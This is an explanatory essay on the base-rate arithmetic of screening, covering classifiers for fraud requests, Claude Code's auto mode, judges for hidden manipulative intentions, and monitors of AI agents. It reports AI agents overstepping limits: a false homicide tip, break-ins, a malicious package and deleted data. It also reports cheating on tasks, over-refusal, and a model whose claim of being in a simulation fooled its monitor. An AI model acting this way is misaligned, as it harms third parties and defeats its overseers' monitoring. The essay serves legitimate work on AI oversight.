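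Many fraudulent requests look ordinary, as Heiding and colleagues' requests for an "email" did. But a provider can look at an account's requests together. An account that asks for payment reminders in the names of 50 different suppliers is suspicious, even if each request looks ordinary.

A false positive in this kind of screening is often a refusal of a harmless request. According to gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own report, the rate of these refusals fell from 0.83% to 0.04% with Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a million requests include 20 from fraudsters, and the model refuses all 20. At the older rate, it would also refuse about 8,300 honest requests, so 0.24% of its refusals would be correct. At the newer rate, it would refuse about 400 honest requests, and 4.8% of its refusals would be correct. The newer rate may be good enough, because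 a customer can usually rephrase the request and try again.

Some filters are much less selective. Anthropic's classifiers for hacking end a session as soon as they flag one turn. In September 2026, Anthropic tested them on records of three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The classifiers would have stopped all three, but they reacted within the first few pages, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have stopped a legitimate exercise too, and Anthropic doesn't use them in its security tests because they flag so much. Catching all three incidents is also compatible with a true recall as low as 37%.

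A filter also has to be switched on, and no measurement of its accuracy would reveal that it was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case.

### Checking an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer and sometimes does more than the user wanted. Anthropic keeps an internal log of these incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database.

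Asking the user to approve each action is a weak safeguard. Hyrax reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, so the prompts resemble an alarm that is nearly always false. In a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, people blocked 143, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the later commands were no harder to judge, this decline is more direct evidence of alert fatigue than the email experiments provided. An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not decline during the session.

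Anthropic sells this classifier as "auto mode", and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that most individual and team customers would get it automatically. The classifier checks proposed actions before they run, except those a rule already allows. Anthropic's test results, as gu-log (2026) reproduces them, show fewer false alarms and more misses, which is the usual effect of a cascade.

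| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among 10,000 actions from real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real "overeager" actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If one action in 10,000 were overeager, the first stage would have a precision of 0.1% and the full system 2%. In a task with 200 actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be 55%, assuming independent errors. This is tolerable because the agent sees the reason for a block and can try something else, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row.

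The miss rate is less certain than the false positive rate because it is based on only 52 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes a stress test with far worse results. The test covered four routine maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old branches, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 harmful actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). The likelihood ratio was just under 1, so a block in this test was no evidence that the action was harmful. Another Claude model decided which actions counted as harmful, with some human checking, and a different judge might have classified some of them differently.

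### Judging hidden intentions

It is harder to tell whether a chatbot's answer manipulates its reader than whether a branch was deleted. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) studies "hidden intentions", its term for covert agendas in a model's answers that can steer what users believe or do. Someone may build in such an agenda deliberately, or it may arise by accident during training.

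Their ten categories of hidden intention include strategic vagueness, false claims of expertise, invented consensus, unsafe code and disinformation. Others cover commercial and political manipulation, emotional pressure, and flattery that reinforces what the user already thinks. The tenth, "safetyism", is excessive caution, including refusing legitimate requests, so a misuse screener's wrongful refusal could count as a hidden intention.

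The researchers set up two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, to show each behaviour when a certain topic came up. They collected answers to 4,000 prompts, half with a hidden intention and half without, and had LLMs judge them. In one version, the researchers told the judges which behaviour to look for. In a harder version, they asked only about manipulation in general, because a real auditor may not know what kind to expect.

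The table uses each judge's average error rates to calculate its precision at four base rates.

| Judge | Misses | False positives | Precision at 50% | At 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told what to look for | 12% | 10% | 90% | 32% | 8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, general instructions | 20% | 19% | 81% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4, general instructions | 27% | 10% | 88% | 28% | 7% | 0.7% |
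| o3, general instructions | 52% | 3% | 94% | 46% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, general instructions | 2% | 66% | 60% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

For safetyism alone, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 82% on the balanced set when told what to look for. At a base rate of 5%, the same error rates give a precision of 19%. OpenAI's o3 has the highest precision in the table, but it misses more than half of the manipulative answers. At a base rate of 0.1%, a person checking its alarms would still read more than 60 answers for each one that was actually manipulative.

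Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't close the gap, but their comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-4.1 is slightly more encouraging. On the balanced set, GPT-5.4 had a lower F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Its likelihood ratio was higher, though, at 7.3 compared with 4.2, so its precision at low base rates was about 70% higher. Even so, at a base rate of 0.1%, the ratio would have to be about 1,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

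The manipulation in this test was overt and confined to a single answer, which made it easier to detect. Subtler manipulation spread over a long conversation would probably lower recall. However, some of the false positives may be correct, because each answer was labeled for only one category and a judge that flagged a different manipulation could be marked wrong. The judges also answered only yes or no, and a judge that gave scores could use a stricter threshold. Nobody knows the real base rate of hidden intentions in ordinary use, so an auditor can't yet tell which column of the table applies.

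### Why alarms become less reliable as models improve

There is better data on cheating by agents, at least in tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

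OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The table applies a hypothetical monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate to 10,000 runs of each model. The last row adds a hypothetical model that cheats once in 10,000 runs.

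| Model | Runs with cheating | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 5,090 | 4,581 | 509 | 49 | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 410 | 369 | 41 | 96 | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80 | 72 | 8 | 99 | 42% |
| Imaginary model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.9% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but its alarms become less reliable down the table because the models cheat less. A user should still prefer the models lower in the table, since fewer cheats get past the monitor. But a company that upgrades its agents may also need to upgrade its monitor. For alarms about Astra to have the same 79% precision as alarms about Fable, the monitor's false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.19%.

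The 42%, 79% and 99% rates come from test scenarios Gray Swan chose in which cheating was possible, so they don't apply to ordinary use. Other tests give quite different rates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for banned shortcuts in hacking exercises, running each model 475 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

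Misconduct seems to be much rarer in everyday work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's monitors found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. These rates are per response, and a task may contain hundreds of responses. They also leave out whatever the monitors missed. Still, at one in 500,000, the imaginary monitor would raise over 5,000 false alarms for each true one.

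### What rare misses can cost

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for witnesses, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

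Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. A monitor that only compared actions with this list might have let the tip through. The wording would not have revealed that the tip was false either, since a real witness could have written the same sentences. But the full record could have shown a monitor that the writer was an AI in a test and had never been on that street.

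Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had not noticed it because the notification email had gone to spam. The spam filter happened to save detectives' time, but it might also have caught a message from a real witness. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that such cases involve grieving families.

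Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and other unwanted acts on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but these few misses still led it to switch off live internet access for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

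The break-ins during security exercises did more damage. In each exercise, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a practice target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its practice target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

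To look for similar cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models did. A first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known, which involved seven runs (about one in 69 million), and nothing else as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had 9,200 transcripts to read, which would take about 1,500 hours at ten minutes each.

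### How monitoring AI differs from screening for fraud

As in email filtering, the behavior being screened for is rare, reviewers have limited time and cascades are useful. The main advantage of monitoring an AI agent is a fuller record. An email filter has only a message and some history, whereas a developer can read the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and every action. Unlike an investigator of human fraud, the developer can also restart the agent from any point, change one fact and see whether it behaves differently. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and found that stronger hints that its victims were real barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

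A complete record helps only if someone searches the right part of it. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the company found a fourth incident there weeks later, while gathering material for an outside investigation.

The monitor may also have the same weaknesses as the model it watches. Anthropic ran two of its monitors on the records of the three main incidents: auto mode, which blocks actions before they happen, and an offline monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, which reads transcripts afterwards.

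| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, too few to catch the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, probably only because the model had described the harm |

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the offline monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%. Srivastav and colleagues saw something similar in one of their judges, which often used its own reasoning to explain away manipulative answers. But the offline monitor seems to have needed the monitored model's reasoning to catch the internal research model, so hiding it is not a complete solution. A developer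 could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any alarm from either run, but this would add false alarms.

Two monitors that each miss 10% of incidents would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, and the full 10% if they missed the same ones. In Anthropic's test, auto mode largely failed on one incident and the offline monitor on another, so using both would probably have caught all three. Three incidents are far too few to show that this holds in general.

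AI agents may also recognise that they are being tested. Willison quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the police tip. In one set of tests about extreme misconduct, the model so often said it was being tested that Anthropic chose not to report the full results. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured base rate will be too low. The measured rate can also be too high. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Asking the model about its behaviour afterwards isn't a reliable check, since UK AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half of the time.

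The harm from an agent's misconduct is also hard to estimate in dollars. Fraud losses are already in dollars, so a company can work out how likely fraud must be before an alarm is worth a $50 review. An agent's misconduct could cost $1,000 in wasted police time or, if the agent damages critical systems, $1 billion. The break-even probability would be about 5% in the first case and one in 20 million in the second, and no current monitor can estimate probabilities precisely enough to use the second as a cut-off.

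A developer can partly avoid the problem by choosing a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for test environments that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a test by mistake wastes some computing time, whereas a bank that stops a legitimate payment may cause a customer to lose a house.
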